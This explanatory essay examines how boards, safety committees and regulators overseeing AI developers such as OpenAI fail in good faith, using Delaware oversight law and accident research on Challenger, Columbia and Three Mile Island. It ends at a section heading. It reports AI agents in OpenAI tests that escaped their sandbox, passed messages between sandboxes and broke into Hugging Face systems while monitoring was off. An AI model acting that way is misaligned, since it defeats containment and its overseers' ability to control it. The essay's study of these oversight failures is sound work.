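# How oversight of AI developers fails without wrongdoing, and which safeguards prevent it

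## The bodies that check AI developers and what it means to fail in good faith

Oversight of AI developers means checking the decisions that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make when they train, test and release advanced AI systems. An oversight body is any group with a duty to do that checking, such as a board of directors, a safety committee or a regulator. It can fail because someone deceives it or because its members knowingly neglect their duty. It can also fail while everyone concerned is trying to do the job properly. For example, nobody may pass on the news, nobody may be sure whose decision it is, or the review may come a week too late to change anything. Honest failures attract less attention than scandals, and they need different remedies, because dismissing a dishonest manager does not help a committee that never receives the reports it needs.

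### Who checks an AI developer

The board of directors usually has the broadest powers, including the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive. Directors of an ordinary company look after the shareholders' interests, while directors of a nonprofit look after its charitable mission. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a nonprofit board sits above the company's own board. Boards meet only now and then, so they often hand safety to a committee of a few directors. Below the board, a company may have an advisory group of its own staff, who know the technology far better than most directors but work for the people they advise.

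Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of the company's directors, rising to a majority once the arrangement has fully taken effect. Their influence on any particular safety decision is indirect because it comes through the directors they choose.

Outside evaluators test models and safeguards and report what they find. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four of them (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began assessing the company's models and monitoring in November 2026, under an arrangement that includes a secure on-site environment and protocols for disputes and publication. Evaluators can publish the problems they find, but someone else normally decides whether to stop work.

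Regulators are public officials outside the companies who apply rules to the whole industry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's account of how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Under these rules, OpenAI has to report certain serious incidents to the authorities by fixed deadlines, and the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees risk for European purposes.

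State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states, have a different kind of authority over OpenAI under charity law. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

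### OpenAI's chain of oversight

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, sets out the internal steps for deciding whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and recommend stronger ones. OpenAI states that the SAG has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot hold up a decision. Management, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair, makes every final decision, and may decide without the SAG taking part.

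The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, oversees management's decisions. It can review them and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee was weaker when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. Its four directors included the chief executive, Sam Altman, five senior employees also served on it, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board. By the autumn of 2025, its chair was the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who had no seat on the company's own board, and the committee could halt a release.

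The present arrangement comes from an agreement that OpenAI reached in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out that the original proposal would have left a separate nonprofit doing philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety. Under pressure from the attorneys general, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Both officials then declined to object, in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments for California.

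In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared each of these commitments with the public record. The table below follows that review except on one point, which has since changed. The coalition complained that only Kolter sat on the Foundation's board without also sitting on the company's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) has since announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site hostile to the company, counts him as the second director, out of eleven, who serves only the Foundation.

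| Commitment | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In force |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and never the shareholders' financial interests | In the company's charter; Not For Private Gain doubts that practice matches it |
| The SSC belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety-related actions | Committee in place; contract unpublished |
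| The SSC can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board | Kolter holds the post |
| Within a year, a second director serves only the Foundation | Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company supplies the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Agreement unpublished |
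| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of mission | No known occasion so far |

The attorneys general can follow all this up. Senior people from the company are to be available to California's office every quarter, and directors from the Foundation twice a year. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the bodies with more power in this chain are further from the work and know less about it. The SAG has no power to decide, although it sees the evidence. California can go to court, but it knows mainly what OpenAI tells it. The California Attorney General signed the memorandum "expressly and solely relying" on the company's information and representations.

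The documents also fit together badly in places. OpenAI wrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, when it had one board. It now has two, and the framework doesn't specify which one may reverse a decision by management. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the policy by August 2026.

### The six stages of a check

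For any of these bodies to do its job, five steps must follow an event, in this order: someone notices it, someone (often a different person) understands what it means, the news reaches the body, the body decides what to do, and someone carries out the decision. The check fails if any step fails, so a long chain can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If, for illustration, each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole check would work about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

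In the case behind Constantin's headline, people did notice warning signs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By Not For Private Gain's account, an OpenAI team had seen as early as May that AI agents from separate sandboxes were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but the team did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier sandbox failures. If nobody did, the committee had no occasion to use its power to intervene, however strong that power looks in the table above.

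Four mechanisms can break a check without anyone's dishonesty, and they tend to do their damage at different stages.

Information asymmetry means that the people under oversight know things which the overseers do not know and cannot easily find out. It makes it harder for overseers to notice problems and understand them. A director cannot spot an odd pattern in logs that only engineers read, and may not recognise it even when shown the logs. Sometimes the people under oversight lack the information too. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the company acknowledged that this software did not run on the tests involved in the incident, so neither management nor the committee had its findings.

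An unclear mandate mostly interferes with a body's decisions. A mandate is the written scope of what a body may examine, decide and enforce. If it is vague, members can have the facts and still not know whether the matter is theirs to decide. The SSC's right of approval covers company actions "relating to safety and security", a phrase whose scope OpenAI has not publicly defined. Vagueness can also keep a matter from reaching the body, because an employee may see no reason to refer it if no trigger (a condition that makes a review compulsory) clearly applies.

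Timing is different because a check can fail even when every stage works. The members may receive the news, understand it and decide sensibly, but too late for the decision to be carried out, because the model is already out or the test has run. A review that comes in time but gives members one evening to consider a month's worth of evidence has much the same effect, except that the body appears to have approved.

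Poor communication can make oversight fail before or after a decision. Someone close to the work may understand the danger, but the warning goes to the wrong person or is worded so mildly that nobody acts. Or the oversight body explains its decision so badly that the people whose cooperation it needs refuse to go along, which was part of the trouble when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

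### What counts as good faith

A good-faith failure occurs when an oversight body fails to do its job and the failure can be explained without deceit, bribery or a knowing breach of duty. The body may still deserve blame. A failure can meet this definition even if dishonesty turns out to be the real cause, because the definition requires only that the known facts can be explained without it.

Good-faith failure includes negligence. A director who skims a long safety report the night before a vote and misses the crucial paragraph has done the job badly, but did not know that anything was wrong. Replacing that director may matter less than asking why the paragraph was on page 60.

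Wilful blindness does not count as failing in good faith. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the United States Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Someone who treats safety evidence that way knows enough to be in breach. Wilful blindness is hard to prove in practice, because a committee's minutes look the same whether its members never thought to ask or deliberately avoided asking.

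Selective disclosure can be either good faith or deceit. Every report to a board leaves things out, since no board could read everything. If a manager drops a failed test from a summary because the team found a fault in the test, repeated it properly and got a pass, that is ordinary editing. If the manager drops it because the board would have asked for another month, that is deceit, even though the summary would read the same. A harder case is a manager who sincerely thinks the failure was a fluke, but whose launch date makes that belief convenient. This counts as good faith because the definition asks for honest belief, but the classification is uncomfortable because people fairly easily come to believe what benefits them.

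Commercial pressure is also compatible with good faith. Wanting to launch before a competitor is normal in business, and it can distort the judgement of people who intend no harm. But a company's rules can make acting on that pressure a breach of duty. OpenAI's charter forbids the company's directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. A director who knowingly lets expected revenue tip a safety vote therefore breaches a duty, although a director of an ordinary company who did the same might not. An OpenAI director who is only vaguely aware of the revenue and finds the reassuring evidence more persuasive does not breach it. Not For Private Gain observed that both directors who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Such a tie is a reason to examine a decision more closely, but it cannot show what the director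 was thinking.

### How Delaware law draws the line

Courts in Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI's nonprofit and a great many American companies, have spent thirty years on a related question: when are directors personally liable for failing to notice that something was going badly wrong? The line of cases begins with *Caremark* (1996), which involved a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its directors had not known of any crime. Chancellor William Allen, approving a settlement of the shareholders' suit, wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the bad faith required for liability.

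The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags. The facts of *Stone* come close to a pure good-faith failure. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had not filed legally required reports of suspicious transactions, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The directors won because they had a compliance programme and received regular reports from it.

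For years afterwards, shareholders almost never got such a claim past the first hearing. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream that caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Shareholders alleged that managers had seen test results showing contamination, while the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. Blue Bell answered that it had complied with food-safety regulations. The court replied that compliance was not a system for keeping the board informed about the one risk on which the company's survival depended. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned similarly about Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, heard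 about safety when managers chose to raise it, and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

Both rulings came before any trial, when judges must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The decisions therefore show which facts would amount to bad faith if proved, but not what the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing actually knew or intended.

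Much like the definition above, the Delaware test counts conscious disregard as bad faith but not carelessness. But the courts are deciding who should pay, and for that purpose an honest attempt at a reporting system does much to protect directors, whether or not the system works. OpenAI's memorandum holds the Foundation's directors to the duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law. Because the Foundation has a safety committee with written powers, a complaint that its directors made no attempt at oversight would be hard to sustain. A plaintiff would have to argue that they knowingly ignored red flags, which would depend on what had reached them. So once a committee has made a real effort to set up reporting, the less it hears, the safer its members are from this kind of claim. A court could well clear a committee whose reporting line had failed completely on the one occasion that mattered.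 In 2023 the Court of Chancery narrowed this gap somewhat, in a case about McDonald's, by holding that officers as well as directors owe a duty of oversight, which includes passing red flags upwards.

### Judging a failure afterwards

Judges, and anyone else who reviews a failure later, already know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee after learning that it occurred. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect on judgements of blame in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They gave volunteers the same evidence about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those asked to decide in advance whether the city should take the precaution, 24 per cent said it should. Of those told that the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed, 57 per cent found the city negligent. Warning a further group about hindsight made no real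 difference.

Hindsight makes it very hard to judge fairly the advice of 27 June that stopping OpenAI's test was not required. We now know what the agents did next, but the responders knew only that some activity looked suspicious. To judge the advice fairly, we would need to know how many other alerts that month looked just as suspicious and came to nothing. This does not refute the criticism, though. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable from what OpenAI knew at the time, and cites an employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That claim can be tested against records from before the outcome, such as messages, minutes and the alerts themselves.

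Those records are often private, and people disagree about what they show. Describing how a failure could have happened honestly does not show that it did, or clear anyone involved. A weak reporting line can explain why a board never heard of a problem, but it is also what a manager with something to hide would want. Equally, proof that one person lied would not show that the reporting line was sound. Official inquiries into the Hugging Face incident are under way. California's attorney general is investigating it, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, as *OpenAI Report Card* recounts. The missing monitoring helps explain how the agents went unseen, but it does not explain why the tests ran without it or who knew that they did.

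## How organisations fail when people follow the rules

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how organisations cause disasters without meaning to, mostly in mining, power generation, aviation and spaceflight. In many of these cases, investigators looking for a culprit found that people had done roughly what their employer expected. The researchers disagree about why this leads to disaster and whether anyone can prevent it. In 2026, several papers applied their theories to AI developers.

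### Dangers that build up unseen

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner examined public inquiries into three disasters. In one, a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, killing 144 people. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger three years earlier.

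Turner's account, which he expanded in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), begins with an organisation whose beliefs about its hazards seem adequate and whose precautions match those beliefs. Events that contradict the beliefs then accumulate, but people miss or misread them. Turner called this stage the incubation period. It ends when an incident exposes the gap between the beliefs and the actual hazards. Disaster follows, and after the rescue people revise their beliefs and rules.

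*Barry Turner*, a 2023 study of Turner's work, sets out his four reasons why warning signs go unnoticed. People hold rigid assumptions, so they dismiss complaints from outsiders or focus on a smaller problem that hides the larger one. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Safety rules fall out of date, and nobody remarks on breaches. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. Turner's theory covers only events that people missed or misread, not warnings that somebody understood and then mishandled. It is therefore largely a theory of good-faith failure, though Turner added that powerful organisations get to decide which hazards count.

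The psychologist James Reason asked how such hidden problems get past an organisation's defences. In *Human Error* (1990) he separated active failures, such as a pilot pulling the wrong lever, from latent failures, which designers and managers create long before an accident and which do no harm until something else goes wrong. OpenAI's tests without monitoring software would be an example of a latent failure. Reason compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, and said accidents happen when the holes line up. The essay *Disaster Incubation* presents this as an advance on Turner's work because it connects slow organisational decay to the final mistake before an accident.

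Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random. This criticism fits the picture better than it fits Reason's own view, which was that one bad management decision could open holes in several slices. A budget cut, for instance, can both remove an inspector and delay repairs.

### Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents would happen however well people behaved. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow explains the theory in *Accidents, Normal*. Every part of a system can fail. In a system with complex interactions, two or more small failures occasionally combine in a way that no designer anticipated, and the operators cannot understand what they are seeing. If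 the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one process follows another quickly with little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands the problem.

Both conditions matter. A university is complex, but it has slack, so if a lecturer is ill, someone else can teach the class. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. Perrow classed nuclear plants as dangerous because they have both properties. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, though operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, and over half the core melted.

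There had been warnings. In 1977 operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same move, at low power and without damage. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* describes what happened next at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors. An engineer wrote a memo proposing that the company alert its customers. The memo went to the customer service department, which treated it as a question of interrupted service, while the engineers were worried about a meltdown. Months later someone asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler and was told, in effect, that there was no problem. He couldn't tell which problem the manager meant, and he let it drop.

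The presidential commission on the accident saw the handling of the memo as a failure of communication. The manager insisted that the memo had been a low priority. Perrow agreed, arguing that the department had more pressing work and that the ranking looked wrong only because of the accident. Perrow's view is generous, since someone could have asked a second question at the water cooler. But he is right that the plants were sending regulators some 2,000 incident reports a year, and that a reader who treated every one as urgent would have got nowhere.

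Perrow also saw a conflict over who should make decisions in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, because decisions must be quick and only the people at the top see the whole system. But complexity also calls for local control, because only the people nearest a fault can make sense of it. He doubted that an organisation could have both. AI developers face the same difficulty in deciding whether the power to stop a test should lie with the directors, who answer for the company, or with the engineer who has noticed something odd in a log.

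### Drifting away from safety

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, thought the kind of coincidence Perrow described explained too little. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he read court reports on Chernobyl, Bhopal and other disasters as describing organisations that had moved steadily towards an accident under pressure to cut costs.

In his model, people at work have some freedom within three limits: the company must not go bankrupt, the workload must stay bearable, and the operation must stay safe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push the operation towards the safety limit. Because a hazardous system has several layers of defence, a breach of one layer has no visible effect, so nobody learns how close the operation is to that limit. Eventually an ordinary variation in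 somebody's work triggers an accident.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Different people had decided on its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Punishing the crew member who left the doors open, or adding a check on him, would have left the pressures in place.

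Rasmussen observed that people hardly ever follow written instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by doing exactly that. So after any accident, an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift, which confirms that the model is internally consistent. But the pressures behind the drift were built into the simulation, so it can't show how common they are.

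Scott Snook, a former American army officer, showed how such shortcuts can combine to cause an accident. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a 1994 incident over northern Iraq in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook called the cause practical drift. Planners write rules for a whole operation, and each unit adapts the ones that don't suit its daily work. This does no harm while the units work apart, but each unit goes on assuming that the others follow the original rules. The fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the zone, as the rules required, but the helicopter crews had long been in the habit of entering before them.

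Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned these ideas into a method. She treats safety as a control problem, like keeping a room at the right temperature. A controller, who may be a pilot, a manager or a regulator, gives instructions, receives feedback and keeps a mental picture of the system's condition. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes her model as a hierarchy of such loops, from machinery up to institutions. Even if no component breaks, an accident can happen when the controller gives no instruction, gives the wrong one, gives it at the wrong time or stops too soon. Often the controller acted sensibly on an outdated picture of the system.

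### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint between two segments of a booster rocket.

Engineers had known about the problem with the shuttle's seals for years. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the sealing rings, and the design did not allow for any erosion. Engineers measured the damage, calculated that the ring could survive worse, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and declared the risk acceptable. Erosion recurred on later flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. When a sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.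 The damage accepted at one review became the standard for the next, so the damage NASA would tolerate grew without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, pointing out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice over their engineers' objections. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F. The officials who gave the final permission had not heard about the call.

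The presidential commission under William Rogers concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan began with a similar view, and recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she expected "a typical case of misconduct". In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she calls this explanation the amoral calculator model, in which managers weigh up the gains from breaking a rule and decide that breaking it is worthwhile.

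The records changed her mind, and she found that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, according to a summary by the research site Psych Safety. NASA expected engineers to support their concerns with numbers, and these engineers had a well-founded worry but weak charts. Once their managers had decided, the engineers stopped arguing, as subordinates normally did. NASA's booster managers considered the matter settled at their level and believed the reporting rules did not require them to take it higher.

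Vaughan explains the years of accepted damage better than the commission did, but the teleconference is harder to explain her way. Thiokol's managers overruled their own specialists without new data, and everyone on the call could tell that NASA, their customer, was displeased. The managers may have sincerely believed the launch was safe, as Vaughan argues, but they may have believed it partly because NASA wanted them to. Not everyone conformed, either. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, held to the advice not to launch and later told the commission about the call, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

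Perrow blamed the Challenger disaster on large, avoidable mistakes and did not count it as a normal accident, because a known part had failed in a way that engineers had predicted.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle disintegrated on its way back to Earth, and again all seven astronauts died.

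Foam had been breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank for two decades before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which pictures existed. Under the original design requirements, nothing was supposed to strike the shuttle, but because every damaged shuttle had returned safely, managers treated foam damage as something to repair between flights. Two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece from the same part of the tank as the one that later struck Columbia hit a booster, and NASA kept flying.

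This time engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. The board identified three separate requests. None went through the mission's formal chain of command as a requirement, a need that the responsible managers had formally recognised. One engineer, for instance, asked through his own department, engineering. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for pictures, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. Nobody she asked did, and NASA withdrew its enquiry to the Defense Department. One of those engineers drafted an e-mail describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it.

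To establish a requirement for the photographs, the engineers needed evidence that the wing was badly damaged, and the best evidence would have been the photographs themselves. In Leveson's terms, managers were relying on an old picture of the system and had turned down the feedback that could have corrected it. The board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle unsafe, when they should have been able to demand proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof.

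Ham's question was reasonable for a busy manager, who can't request spy satellite images every time someone is curious. But by asking about a "requirement", she could check whether the paperwork existed without finding out why anyone was worried. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had known about the damage early. Its proposed remedy included a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme.

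### Can good organisations prevent such accidents?

While Perrow was arguing that some systems would always fail, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley were studying dangerous organisations that rarely failed, including American aircraft carriers. Young crews with high turnover land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck, yet serious accidents are uncommon. The researchers found that authority followed rank in quiet periods but passed to whoever knew most when flying became intense. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing.

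That is a direct reply to Perrow's dilemma, because the carrier switches between centralised and decentralised control from moment to moment. The psychologist Karl Weick added that a strong shared culture can partly replace central control, since people trained to think alike can act separately without working against each other. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of such "high-reliability organisations", which include a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify and a commitment to resilience.

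Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of the United States' nuclear weapons, a case that ought to have favoured the optimists. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

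Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted better. Perrow reports that rival groups within the military protected their own interests, so training was often ineffective and people learned the wrong lessons or none. La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had described how some organisations manage danger well, and had never promised that those organisations would avoid all accidents.

The close calls cannot settle the matter, because the wiring failure supports Perrow's view and the officer's decision to stop the planes supports Berkeley's. Sagan's evidence about learning is more damaging to the Berkeley view, because an organisation that explains away its near misses lacks the habit that is supposed to make it reliable. Even so, Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, seems right that the two schools can coexist. Perrow's theory covers a small class of unavoidable accidents, while the Berkeley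 research concerns the much larger number that people could prevent.

### Explaining too much

All these theories are better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl exploded two years later. But he classed Chernobyl, like the 2011 Fukushima disaster, as a failure of management, so his forecast came true for reasons outside his theory.

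Part of the trouble is that researchers mostly study failures. Perrow complained that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, without visiting the plants that had A and B but no accident. Hindsight makes this worse. He describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors had declared very safe. When it released toxic gas shortly afterwards, the inspectors returned and called it an accident waiting to happen.

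The concepts can also be applied too broadly. Turner and his colleague Nick Pidgeon complained that complexity and coupling were hard to measure and might not be independent of each other. Three Mile Island can be explained as a normal accident in Perrow's sense, as the result of an incubation period in Turner's sense, during which a memo was ignored, or as a case of drift. A theory that can explain any accident gives a safety committee little help in deciding which of forty anomalies to investigate. However, Perrow cites a 1999 study of chemical plants by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling and supported his theory.

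A more serious worry is that blaming the system excuses people who did wrong. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use Boeing's 737 MAX as one of three cases of drift that required no wrongdoing. Boeing expanded the powers of its flight-control software step by step, and its own employees did much of the safety work on the regulator's behalf. But in a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about that software. A jury later acquitted the only pilot tried. Both accounts can be partly true, but an analyst who starts by looking for drift may stop before finding the deceit.

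As a rough test for blame, James Reason proposed considering whether a similarly trained person in the same position would have done the same. The test works well for slips on the shop floor, but it clears almost everybody in cases of normalised deviance, because by then everyone in the organisation shares the same low standard.

### Applying the theories to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind normalized deviance and find all four in AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like delay. Each release without a catastrophe makes the next look safer. Divisions between teams keep bad news from the people who decide. Outside oversight weakens, partly because the companies write and run the tests meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and they acknowledge that such cases can show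 how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

The analogy with Boeing is closest on self-testing, where it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. It is weaker on blocked information. Barkett and colleagues cite the public resignations of safety researchers, including Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. But Leike was an executive as well as head of alignment. His complaint that products had taken priority over safety sounds as if his colleagues had heard his concerns and he had lost the argument. Better reporting lines would not have changed the outcome.

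They acknowledge that most of their evidence would look the same if the companies were learning from experience. To distinguish learning from drift, they suggest tracking what prompts each company to revise its safety policy. Revisions that follow new safety findings point to learning, while those that follow competitors' moves point to drift. By this test, OpenAI's record so far would be mixed. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them, but the August 2026 rewrite followed an accident.

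Kroll and colleagues study a wider range of disasters and draw six lessons, including the dangers of constant rush and of cultures that reject bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. Its risk staff responded by changing the model's assumptions, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues add that allowing dissent achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that certain objections will be decisive. Challenger supports this point, since engineers objected to the launch and it still went ahead.

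They also reject the idea that AI is too novel for the old lessons, and point to how large internet companies keep their services running. Engineers there agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. This shows that software companies can hold themselves to a limit. But websites fail often and their failures are easy to count, so managers soon find out whether they set the limit well. Nobody can use the same trial and error to set a limit on catastrophic AI behaviour.

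AI development also differs from the classic cases in its pace. NASA's engineers watched the same joint through 24 flights before Challenger, while an AI company may replace its model within months. People therefore have less time to get used to a particular fault, but past success is also even weaker evidence of safety, because the next model is a different object. Downer's work on aircraft suggests a further danger, the "epistemic accident", in which people act on a well-founded belief that happens to be false. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines jet in flight because tiny cracks had joined up in a way that respected engineering theory had ruled out. Downer expects such accidents to be more common in innovative technologies, and attention to office culture would not prevent them.

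Perrow's theory applies to AI only in some cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone applying the theory should first describe the actual interactions in a particular deployment. For example, an AI agent that can break into a server in minutes is part of a tightly coupled system, but a committee that takes three weeks to decide on a release is not.

The largest gap is in the evidence about AI incidents. Outsiders depend mainly on what the companies choose to publish and what former employees say, so they can seldom tell honest drift from concealment. Vaughan, by contrast, could write her book because a presidential commission had questioned witnesses under oath and published thousands of pages.

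Some of the 2026 papers therefore use the research to look for weaknesses in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a company actively looks for "latent pathogens", Reason's term for hidden faults, as well as whether it has a safety policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) borrows the habits of high-reliability organisations. These habits are harder to transfer to AI developers, because the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had long records of safe operation, which no AI developer has.

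Leveson's method does not require such a record. Analysts draw the control loops, list the instructions that could be dangerous if someone gave them wrongly, late or not at all, and work out how each of these errors might happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this method to AI and derives the requirement that safeguards and oversight match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. An overseer can check whether this requirement is met before anything goes wrong, but only with current information about the model and the safeguards, and most of that information belongs to the company.

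## Overseers who depend on management for information

A board of directors may have the legal power to halt a product or dismiss the chief executive and still have little influence over what the company does. Directors learn about the company mostly from the managers whose decisions they have to check. Economists have studied this problem with simple mathematical models since the 1980s. In these models, managers can steer a board that has full powers, and they don't need to lie to do it. It is harder to establish how often this happens in practice, but some evidence comes from American public companies and from a much-disputed case at OpenAI.

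### Formal and real authority

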